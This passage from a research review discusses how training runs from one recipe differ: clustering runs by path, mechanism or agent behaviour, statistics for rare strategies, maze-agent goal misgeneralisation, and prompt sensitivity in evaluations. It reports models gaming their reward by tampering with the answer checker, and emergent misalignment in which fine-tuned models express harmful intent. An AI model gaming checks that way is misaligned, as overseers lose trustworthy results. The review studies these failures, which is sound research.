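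The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variation in learning time on this task. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run that learns late must spend longer in the states that come before learning. The figure doesn't mean that a researcher could forecast learning time from the early part of a run's path, and Hu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Whether some runs took a slower detour depended on the training setup as well as the task. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed the same path. After the researchers removed two components that stabilise training, the runs split between two paths. Those on the slow path needed 7,260 steps on average, and those on the fast path needed 3,530. In the addition task, restoring a stabilising component and using smaller batches removed the split and made learning about 30 times faster.

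The path a run took may reveal little about what it learned. Runs that took the detour could still add correctly in the end. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model and finds nearly the same large-scale internal structure in all of them, though one part developed through different stages in two of the seeds. Grouping those runs by path could separate models that ended up much alike. The hidden Markov model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, so it can't represent an early event with a delayed effect.

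### Grouping by internal mechanism

Researchers have more recently looked for the computation behind a strategy. Li and colleagues examined the attention heads of their bracket models using only familiar strings. Some heads singled out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which is information a model needs to check nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head leaned towards the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings (scoring above 50%). But about a third of the models that leaned that way had no such head.

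Li and colleagues then tested predictions on held-out models. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen model from the nesting group ranks above a randomly chosen model from outside it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Held-out runs, familiar training settings | Held-out training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a bracket-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
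| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings (depth, width and a penalty on large weights) were the best predictors when the prediction method had already been fitted to models with the same settings. They were almost useless for models with new settings, while the internal signs still worked. The same approach, with a different kind of head, scored 0.76 on 79 models trained on the question-formation task described earlier.

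An attention head can show which group a run belongs to without causing that group's behaviour. When Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of bracket-tracking head became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, but models with another type became better. Disabling the second type to suppress the nesting strategy would therefore have strengthened it.

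Comparing models' internal signals can also show where strategies diverge. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one BERT model to the later layers of another, using the ten best and ten worst models on the word-overlap questions. Joining a good model to a bad one lowered accuracy only when the join was in roughly the last quarter of the network, so the models probably shared most of their earlier processing. The comparison used familiar examples, but Brown and colleagues chose the two groups in advance and did not try to cluster all 100 models.

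Internal signals can't be compared directly if each run arranges them differently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the signals in small transformers trained with different seeds seemed to have nothing in common until the researchers rotated one set to match the other. One run's signals then accounted for more than 96% of the variation in another's. A clustering method that skipped this step could put every run in its own group. Attention patterns avoid the problem because they refer to positions in the text, which are the same for every run.

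### Grouping by what agents do

For models that act as agents, the transcript of an attempt at a task can show the strategy directly. Researchers have used several clustering methods on such records:

- *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) clusters a model's worked solutions with a method that chooses the number of groups from the data. The researchers then read examples and merge groups that use the same approach. They describe every solution with a fixed copy of the original model, so that changes in the measuring tool don't look like changes in strategy.
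- *Divergent Paths* (2026) clusters individual steps, so that each attempt becomes a path through a set of states, much like the training paths of Hu and colleagues.
- *Learning from the Test* (2026) repeatedly merges the most similar attempts and stops at a chosen distance. It finds three or four patterns of behaviour in the simple MountainCar task but hundreds in a simulated walking task.

These studies group attempts or steps. To group training runs, a researcher could cluster the attempts from all runs together and record how often each run uses each strategy. This would distinguish a recipe whose runs all switch between two strategies from one whose runs each stick to one, even if both recipes use each strategy half the time overall.

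*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of agent transcripts, shows how easily differences in tools can be mistaken for differences in strategy. The study covered 64,380 attempts to fix software bugs by 126 combinations of a language model and a framework, the software that supplies the model's tools and workflow. The researchers described each combination with 16 features, such as action types and error rate, and used k-means to sort the combinations into five types.

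The link between a behaviour and success could reverse from one combination to another. Attempts with fewer errors were more likely to succeed in 47 combinations and less likely to succeed in 48. The framework accounted for 64% of the variation in how the number of turns related to success, compared with 10% for the language model. Researchers comparing training runs therefore need to use the same framework for all of them, or the clusters may reflect differences in the software around the model.

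A label such as "cheating" can cover several strategies. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two models that learned to game their reward, one by tampering with the program that checks answers and the other by making the problem easier. The models differed in size and training, so the study doesn't show that changing only the random seed would change how a model cheats. But a safeguard against one method might not stop the other, and an overall cheating rate wouldn't show which method a model uses.

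### Testing whether the clusters are real

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, even if the data contain none. It splits evenly spread scores in almost the same place every time, so repeatability alone doesn't show that groups exist.

Juneja and colleagues encountered this problem with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training. Their map of distances between its fine-tuned copies showed no clear clusters, but k-means divided the copies into two groups anyway. Even the BERT clusters were not sharply separated. Models in the large cluster that lay near the boundary behaved a little more like those in the small one.

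The bracket models are also less sharply divided than their labels suggest. Judging by Li and colleagues' counts, about 130 of the 180 deeper models scored between 10% and 90% on the test strings, although the researchers describe rule-following as a category rather than a matter of degree. Only three models followed the nesting rule perfectly. The 270 models came from 18 recipes with 15 runs each, and all 18 models that relied on the first bracket had one layer and no penalty on large weights. Some of the separation therefore comes from pooling different recipes rather than from chance.

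Several checks make a claim about clusters more credible:

1. **Cluster artificial data.** Generate runs from a single continuous distribution with the same average and spread as the real ones, and apply the same method. The real groups should be much further apart. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a related check on a tool that extracts features from language models. On an untrained model with random weights, most of the features changed from one seed to the next, but an automatic system for describing features still gave them high marks. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence.
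2. **Repeat the clustering.** Change the algorithm's starting point and leave out some runs. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In a study of nerve cells, *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) found that one common method became very sensitive to its starting point as the number of clusters grew.
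3. **Hold out some runs.** Find the clusters in one set of runs, fix the rule for assigning new ones, and apply it to the rest. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) does something similar with failed solutions. It finds clusters in those of one model family and applies them to another, and the same cluster was the largest in 42 of 50 repetitions.
4. **Predict answers to new questions.** Write down how each group should behave on a test that played no part in the clustering, then run the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that two explanations can both be reproducible, and that only their different predictions for unfamiliar cases can decide between them.

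The fourth check needs a simple baseline. For the BERT models, a researcher could find the clusters in 70 runs, assign the other 30 to them, and use those assignments to predict how each of the 30 would answer a new kind of word-overlap question. The clusters would be informative if they predicted the answers better than accuracy on familiar examples did. If a continuous measure, such as a model's distance from the cluster boundary, predicted them better still, reporting that measure would be more accurate than reporting a cluster label.

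A run's label also applies only to the checkpoint at which it was assigned. In one of Liao and Liang's runs, the model's apparent rule reversed near step 12,000 of 16,000 while its accuracy stayed the same. Grouping the same runs at several checkpoints shows whether the runs have stopped changing groups.

Small clusters are hard to validate. If a cluster contains 12% of runs, a held-out set of 30 runs will include three or four of them on average. The single unusual grammar model can't be in both the set used to find clusters and the set used to check them, so showing that it represents a distinct strategy would require more runs or a closer study of that model.

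## Finding a strategy that only a few runs learn

Only one of the 48 grammar models fell outside the main cluster. If one run in 48 is the true rate, a researcher who trained 20 models would find no such model about two times in three. The chance of finding a rare strategy depends on the share of runs that learn it and the number of runs the researcher trains.

### The chance of seeing it at least once

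Suppose that a share *q* of all the runs a recipe could produce learn a certain strategy. One run lacks it with probability 1 − *q*. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them lack it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the strategy | Chance in 3 runs | Chance in 10 runs | Chance in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
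| 20% | 49% | 89% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 1 in 512 | 0.6% | 2% | 18% | about 1,530 |

The formula applies only if the test always reveals the strategy. If the test detects it in only half the runs that have learned it, the effective *q* is halved, and finding a strategy that 2% of runs learn takes 299 runs instead of 149.

A researcher looking for anything unusual needs more runs than one looking for a particular strategy. Suppose a recipe can produce twenty rare strategies, each in 2% of runs. With 149 runs, each strategy has about a 5% chance of going unseen, so on average the researcher misses about one of the twenty. It takes nearly 300 runs to bring the chance of missing at least one below 5%. The same problem arises in safety certification, where engineers monitor many components that have never failed. *Confidence intervals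 for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) argues for limits that account for the number of unseen outcomes.

### When no run shows the strategy

If ten runs all lack a strategy, the recipe may still produce it. The usual upper limit is the value of *q* at which an empty result would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the solution for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect:

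upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A strategy that appears in none of ten training runs could still appear in up to 26% of all runs, at 95% confidence.

The rule of three approximates the upper limit on *q* as 3/*n*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credit it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The smallest series was compatible with a risk as high as 12 in 100, and the largest with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000.

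| Runs without a sighting | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 512 | 0.58% | 0.59% |

The shortcut always overestimates the limit. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for more than 30 cases, though it is already close at 20. It is useless for the three-seed experiments common in machine learning. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The rule applies only when there are no sightings. After one sighting, the 95% limit is about 4.7/*n*.

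An upper limit is a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire when the numbers feed into later decisions. They recommend starting from what is already known about the event. Assuming ignorance instead doesn't lead to a single estimate, because there are several ways to express ignorance. After ten runs in which the strategy never appears, two common ways give average estimates of 8.3% and 4.5%.

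In all these formulas, *n* must be the number of training runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same bound to repeated attempts by one trained model. About 45 attempts without a failure support the claim, at 90% confidence, that the model fails less than 5% of the time. But no number of attempts by that model would show what training with another seed would produce.

### More than a thousand maze agents

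In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they tested the agents in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, the agents generally went for the gem. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designer didn't intend.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They fixed the maze at five squares by five, removed dead ends and drew the objects in pure colours. This reduced the time for one training run on a graphics processor from 40 hours to about 40 minutes.

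They measured competence and preference separately, because an agent that wanders at random also reaches one object before the other. Competence was the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents took about 4, and an agent moving at random took about 96. Preference was the share of test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. Using an invisible object, they estimated that this happens in about 20% of mazes, so they counted a score of 80% as a full preference.

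The first 100 agents differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most preferred the gem and several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents stayed competent in both tests, so competence did not predict which object an agent would choose.

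Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of this to the agents receiving each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. A yellow object appears in both the red and green grids, and an agent can learn to find it using either. On black backgrounds, agents' preferences between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the red line and the yellow gem. Some agents don't fit this explanation. Agent-8894, named like the others after its seed, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had apparently learned something about shape as well.

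### One agent in 512

The largest experiment trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so agents have more ways to find it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and recorded competence and preference each time. They searched the results using sorting, clustering and outlier detection.

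Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The agents were trained to find a white line, so the gem matches the target in colour and the yellow line matches it in shape. Agent-439 might have this preference because it relies on the blue grid, where a yellow line is invisible. But two other agents very strongly preferred blue lines and didn't match Agent-439 on this test, so that explanation is incomplete at best.

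If a strategy appears in one of 512 runs, its estimated frequency is about 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.005% (one run in 20,000) to 1.1% (one in 90).

Even this wide interval is too optimistic, because it assumes the researchers had decided in advance to count agents with this preference, when they were looking for anything odd. If a recipe could produce 100 different oddities, each in one run out of 10,000, a set of 512 runs would contain about five of them. Each would look like a one-in-512 event, although its true rate would be about 20 times lower.

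It is easier to estimate how many runs are unusual in some way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek list ten outliers among the 512 agents, including one that did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. They regard one of the ten as a statistical artefact, and the other nine make up nearly 2% of runs. The figure depends on what counts as unusual, but it suggests that a developer is much more likely to get some kind of unusual model than any particular kind.

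### Outliers that luck produces

The artefact is Agent-6406, which slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. Circular preferences like these can easily arise by chance. If an agent has no real preference among three colours, the three comparisons come out at random, and two of the eight possible outcomes are circular.

The agent's scores in these comparisons were between 45% and 50%. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of a preference near 50% is 1.6 points, so a score of 45% would be unusual in a single test. But 512 agents and 11 tests give 5,632 preference scores. Even if every agent were indifferent, about nine of those scores would be at least five points from 50%. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, a researcher would have to ignore scores within about seven points of 50%. A full preference is 30 points from 50%, so test noise can't plausibly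 explain Agent-439.

A more direct check is to pick out the unusual runs on one set of mazes and measure them again on fresh ones. A real preference will remain, even though a lucky score tends to fall back towards the average. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) applied this check to 60,000 runs of an image classifier, splitting the 10,000 test images into halves. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest runs exceeded 95%. But on the second half, the best run from the first half was no better than average, and the top quarter from the first half beat the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

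Jordan also found cases where the differences between runs were real, such as when training was very short or unstable, or when the test images were unlike the training data. The maze tests also differ from the training data, so real outliers are more plausible there than on an ordinary accuracy test.

Other retests have had mixed results. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the share of images for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter a classifier's answer. They trained ten models on each of two datasets. For handwritten digits, the models' scores on two sets of 50 images correlated at 0.966 or higher, so the seeds that scored well were truly better. For pictures of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311, which is hard to tell from zero with ten models. *Memory or a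 Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in grid worlds, replayed saved checkpoints with new random draws. For one architecture, this changed the verdict on whether a run had learned the task in 8 of 30 runs.

A researcher could reduce the amount of retesting by first giving each of the 512 agents 50 mazes and flagging any that choose the gem in at least 33. This would catch more than 99% of agents with a full preference for the gem. If all the other agents were indifferent, it would also flag about eight of them by chance. Only the flagged agents would then need 1,000 fresh mazes each.

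Testing Agent-439 on new mazes can confirm what it does, but improving the estimate of how often such agents appear requires training more runs with new seeds. If the true rate is one in 512, another 512 runs would contain at least one such agent about 63% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the first was a fluke.

### Unusual gaits among a hundred seeds

In an earlier study, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) showed why small sets of seeds miss such behaviour. They taught simulated robots to move by making random changes to a simple controller and keeping the directions that earned more reward. Their method was fast enough to run 100 seeds on each of six tasks. On the most demanding task, controlling a humanoid robot, half the runs reached a good score within 21 minutes on one machine.

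Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. Other researchers had already seen varied gaits, but the larger set of seeds gave a better idea of how common they were. Mania and colleagues don't give a count for each gait. If a gait appeared in 5% of runs, the standard three-seed test would have missed it 86% of the time.

The odd gaits came from seeds that trained slowly, so a researcher who stopped slow runs early to save computing time would probably have missed many of them. Mania and colleagues also distinguish seeds that eventually reach a high reward from seeds that get stuck with a behaviour that small changes can't improve. On most tasks, about 70% of runs succeeded, but only 20% did on a two-legged walking task.

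### A rare skill or an early one

A strategy can also look rare because most runs haven't learned it yet. In *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes equipment and descends through increasingly difficult floors. One lower floor is a mine where gnome warriors attack. The researchers trained three agents on L40S graphics processors and three on A100s, with the same code and settings. They tested each agent on 10,240 games halfway through training and again at the end. The table shows the percentage of games in which the agent defeated a warrior, out of those in which it reached the mine.

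| Processor and seed | Halfway | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| L40S, seed 0 | 1.0% (10 of 1,006) | 76.0% |
| L40S, seed 1 | 1.1% (7 of 666) | 79.0% |
| L40S, seed 2 | 68.5% (448 of 654) | 74.9% |
| A100, seed 1 | 0% (0 of 470) | 0% (0 of 2,177) |
| A100, seed 4 | 57.0% (397 of 697) | 82.5% |
| A100, seed 5 | 0.2% (2 of 1,305) | 8.8% |

On the A100 at the halfway point, one agent won in 57% of its visits to the mine and the other two almost never won. This difference did not show up in total game scores. Seeds 1 and 4 both averaged 39.4 points, although only seed 4 could beat warriors. On the L40S, the one agent that could fight had the lowest total score of the three.

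Test noise can't explain these numbers, but they are poor evidence that the strategy is rare. If 1% of runs learned to fight, a set of three would include such a run only 3% of the time, and here both sets did. By the end of training, four of the six agents won in most visits, which is compatible with each run's probability of success being anywhere from 22% to 96%.

In the L40S group, the difference was clearly one of timing. Training had 151 sessions, and the halfway test came after session 74. Seed 2's success rate against warriors first exceeded 1% in session 40, while seeds 0 and 1 didn't pass 1% until sessions 105 and 102, respectively. The two late agents then caught up completely.

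The A100 group is harder to interpret. Seed 5 rose from 0.2% to 8.8%, so it may have been learning late. Seed 1 still had no wins in 2,177 visits, which puts its success rate below about 0.14%. It had plenty of practice at reaching the mine, and in 699 of those visits it had already made both a sword and armour of iron or diamond. The same seed reached 79% on the L40S, so the seed number alone doesn't explain the failure. Nor can we conclude that the type of processor caused the difference, because there was only one run of that seed on each.

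The study also doesn't establish that the successful agents all fight the same way. Better equipment doesn't explain their wins, because the early learner on the L40S achieved 405 of its 448 victories without first making both items. Clustering the agents' combat moves with the methods described earlier could show whether some of them fight differently.

Continuing the run would be a weak test of whether seed 1 was slow or permanently stuck. By the end, the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, had fallen to about 1% of its starting value, so the model could hardly change. A better test would be to train several new agents from scratch on a longer schedule and see whether any still failed to win.

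## Differences between architectures and between prompts

Pooling results from different architectures, or from tests with different prompt policies, can split the scores into two groups even when each training recipe produces only one kind of run. A prompt policy is the fixed way of instructing a model in a test, including the wording, examples, tools and number of attempts.

### Two peaks from pooled results

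In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains five runs of architecture A and five of architecture B, then tests every run with two prompts. One prompt contains only the question, and the other adds a worked example.

| Architecture and prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, question only | 20% | 16% | 24% | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| A, worked example | 76% | 72% | 75% | 70% | 77% | 74% |
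| B, question only | 74% | 71% | 77% | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| B, worked example | 78% | 72% | 76% | 80% | 74% | 76% |

A histogram of all 20 scores has two peaks. Five scores lie between 16% and 24%, fifteen lie between 70% and 80%, and none fall in the gap. A quarter of the runs seem never to have learned the skill.

The scores form a single group in every row only when they are split by both architecture and prompt. Splitting by architecture alone leaves one group for B but two for A, and splitting by prompt alone leaves one group for the worked example but two for the question alone. All ten runs have the skill, but the runs with architecture A show it only when the prompt includes a worked example. Training more seeds of A would therefore produce more low scores on the question alone, while adding a worked example to the prompt would remove them.

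The averages over both prompts are also misleading. A averages 47% and B 75%, but they are only two points apart when the prompt includes a worked example.

The 20 scores also come from only ten runs, and the dip test assumes independent scores. A researcher should therefore apply the test to one architecture and one prompt at a time. With five runs in each row, the test still can't rule out a real split.

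### A prompt that works for only some runs

Splitting runs by architecture and prompt doesn't always remove the second peak. For example, five runs of one architecture might produce models with equal knowledge of a subject, only two of which have learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with a letter | 72% | 70% | 2% | 0% | 3% | 29% |
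| Write out the answer | 70% | 71% | 69% | 72% | 68% | 70% |

Asking for a letter works as well as asking for a written answer for two runs and is useless for three, but the means make it look like a poor prompt overall. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the prompt depends on the run. Switching from a written answer to a letter raises run 1's score by 2 points and lowers run 3's by 67. A researcher who asked only for written answers would see one group of runs instead of the two that appear with the letter prompt.

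Averages can completely hide an interaction between runs and prompts. If half the runs scored 80% with one prompt and 0% with another, and the other half did the reverse, every run and each prompt would average 40%.

Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task is a real example, since only seven of the ten largest Pythia runs could do every version of it. The effect of a prompt's wording can also vary between different models. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tests whether seven language models can tell if an item belongs to a set. In one class of prompts, no wording got perfect results from all seven models, and the most common outcome was for a wording to get perfect results from only one. The models were trained with different recipes, so this result doesn't show how often a prompt divides runs of the same recipe.

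### Emergent misalignment in twelve models

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed a wish to harm people after they trained it to write insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how widely this happens in 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained most of the models with two seeds.

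For each model and seed, one copy trained on insecure code and a control copy trained on secure code, using 5,400 examples and about 40 training steps. Each copy then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times each. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the control copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

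| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect consistent if it is significant with both seeds, as it was for two of the 12 models. It was significant with only one of the two seeds for three models and with neither for six. The remaining model had a result for only one seed.

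Averaged over seeds and then over all 12 models, the effect is 0.72 points, but it varies widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 averages 3.74 and supplies more than 40% of the total, while the seven models in the last row all average below 0.3. A developer who relied on the overall average would overestimate the problem in most of the 12 models and greatly underestimate it in DeepSeek-V3.1.

The count of 2 in 12 leaves out Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which have larger average effects than Qwen3-235B but miss the "consistent" label because one result each fell short of significance. Their mixed results don't establish that the seeds produced different kinds of model. Llama's first result narrowly missed the 5% level (p = 0.051), and its standard error is about 0.5 points. If the second result is equally precise, the gap between the two seeds is only about 1.5 times the standard error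 of that gap. In any case, two seeds per model are too few to look for groups of runs.

Larger models tended to show larger effects, with a correlation of 0.67 when GPT-4o was included. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a couple of very large models, or differences between model families, could account for this correlation. Size is not the whole explanation, since the two DeepSeek models have the same number of weights but one shows twice the effect of the other.

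Stopping training early often prevented the problem. For each of the seven cases with a significant effect, the researchers looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than its control. In five of the seven, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task by that checkpoint. But the safe stopping point varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who averaged the two and stopped at step 18 would have stopped one run too late. "Safe" here means only that the test detected no significant difference, so a small one could have gone unnoticed.

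The training data also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, and early stopping never prevented this without losing more than 10% of task performance.

On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its control copy, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained insecure model. Whether early stopping appears to work therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

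### How much wording changes a score

Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when the prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning doesn't. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only layout, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation. With ten layouts for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for one model was 76. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%.

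A few months later, *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on thousands of reworded instructions. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered one model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46. On a rhyming task, the model Falcon scored 74% with its best wording but 17% on average. If every wording had scored either 74% or zero, fewer than a quarter would have scored 74%. The study reports that several models scored close to zero on many wordings, but it doesn't establish that the scores split this cleanly.

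The scoring method can create such groups. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of marking the same science questions under 12 prompts. The first compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, and the second had another AI model judge whether the written answer was right. Under the first method, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Twelve scores spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 21 points, so these must have bunched towards the two ends. Under the second method, the groups disappeared and the standard deviation was half a point.

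Models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on mathematics problems, using six prompt wordings for each model. Some models copied the placeholder "ANSWER" from the instructions instead of replacing it with a number. A histogram that mixes such failures with real attempts could easily have two peaks.

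More recent models are steadier on average, but not on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in four tests and checked that the meaning stayed the same. Across 13 models, the newest from 2025, average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, because gains on some questions largely cancelled losses on others. For up to 23% of questions, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings.

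*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows the drop in percentage points from the normal score to the worst score within each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
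| Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Rewording the prompts hardly affected Claude, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues, but typos did affect it. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results may not reflect how it performs in normal use. Averages over six tests can't show whether the scores under different prompts form groups.

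Open-ended tasks can be more sensitive to prompt wording. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far models' inventions depart from familiar forms, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the standard wording. With five alternative wordings, it averaged 5.27, 6.27, 7.40, 7.67 and 7.97. Two of the six scores are near 5.2 and three are between 7.4 and 8, but six scores are far too few to establish groups.

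### Repeated answers to the same prompt

A model can also give different answers to an identical prompt. Most systems choose words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from variation that remains at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word. That variation can arise because servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the rounding errors described earlier. If two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

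To separate the two sources of variation, a researcher has to ask each prompt several times. If the repeats are independent, then approximately

variance of prompt averages = variance between prompts + (variance between repeats / number of repeats).

*From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts three times each on thermodynamics questions. The prompts' average accuracies ranged from 36% to 54%. Repeats of one prompt had a standard deviation of 5 points, so an average of three has a standard error of about 3. If all 17 prompts were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 18 points, so some prompts really were better, though luck probably widened the gap.

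Romanou and colleagues attribute about half the variation in most open models' results, and over a quarter in the commercial models' results, to the prompt. They treat these figures as upper limits because they ran each prompt only once, and without repeats they can't separate the prompt's effect from random variation.

Whether prompts or repeated sampling account for more of the variance also depends on what a test measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that prompts account for 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas are, and repeated sampling for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts account for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%.

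A few outlying attempts can determine which prompt looks best. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares nine prompt styles with nine attempts each. On two of the tasks, the ranking by mean score depended mostly on which styles happened to have an outlying attempt.

Noise in the answers can also look like a difference between training runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. They looked for runs that were better aligned than others despite learning the training data at least as well. The largest such gap in alignment shrank as they sampled more answers.

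*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging reduces only the sources of error that a study samples repeatedly. A thousand answers to one prompt give a precise score for that prompt but no information about other wordings, and testing more wordings doesn't correct for a poor scoring method.

The same distinction applies to agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) treats consistency over identical attempts and robustness to reworded instructions as separate properties. One measure of consistency is the share of tasks an agent completes on every attempt. Two agents with the same average success rate of 80% can score very differently on this measure. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt at every task will succeed five times in a row on only about 33% of tasks,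 while an agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the others will do so on 80%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar actions each time, which can reveal a change of strategy that success rates don't show.

### Whether to report the mean, the best or the worst prompt

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to summarize a model's scores across prompts depends on how the summary will be used. A company building one application with a fixed prompt needs the score of the best prompt. A developer presenting a general-purpose model should report the mean, because users will phrase their requests in many ways. When every user needs reliable results, the score of the worst plausible prompt matters more. For a dangerous skill, the best prompt's score is the relevant one, since someone who wants to misuse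 the model needs only one prompt that works.

Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

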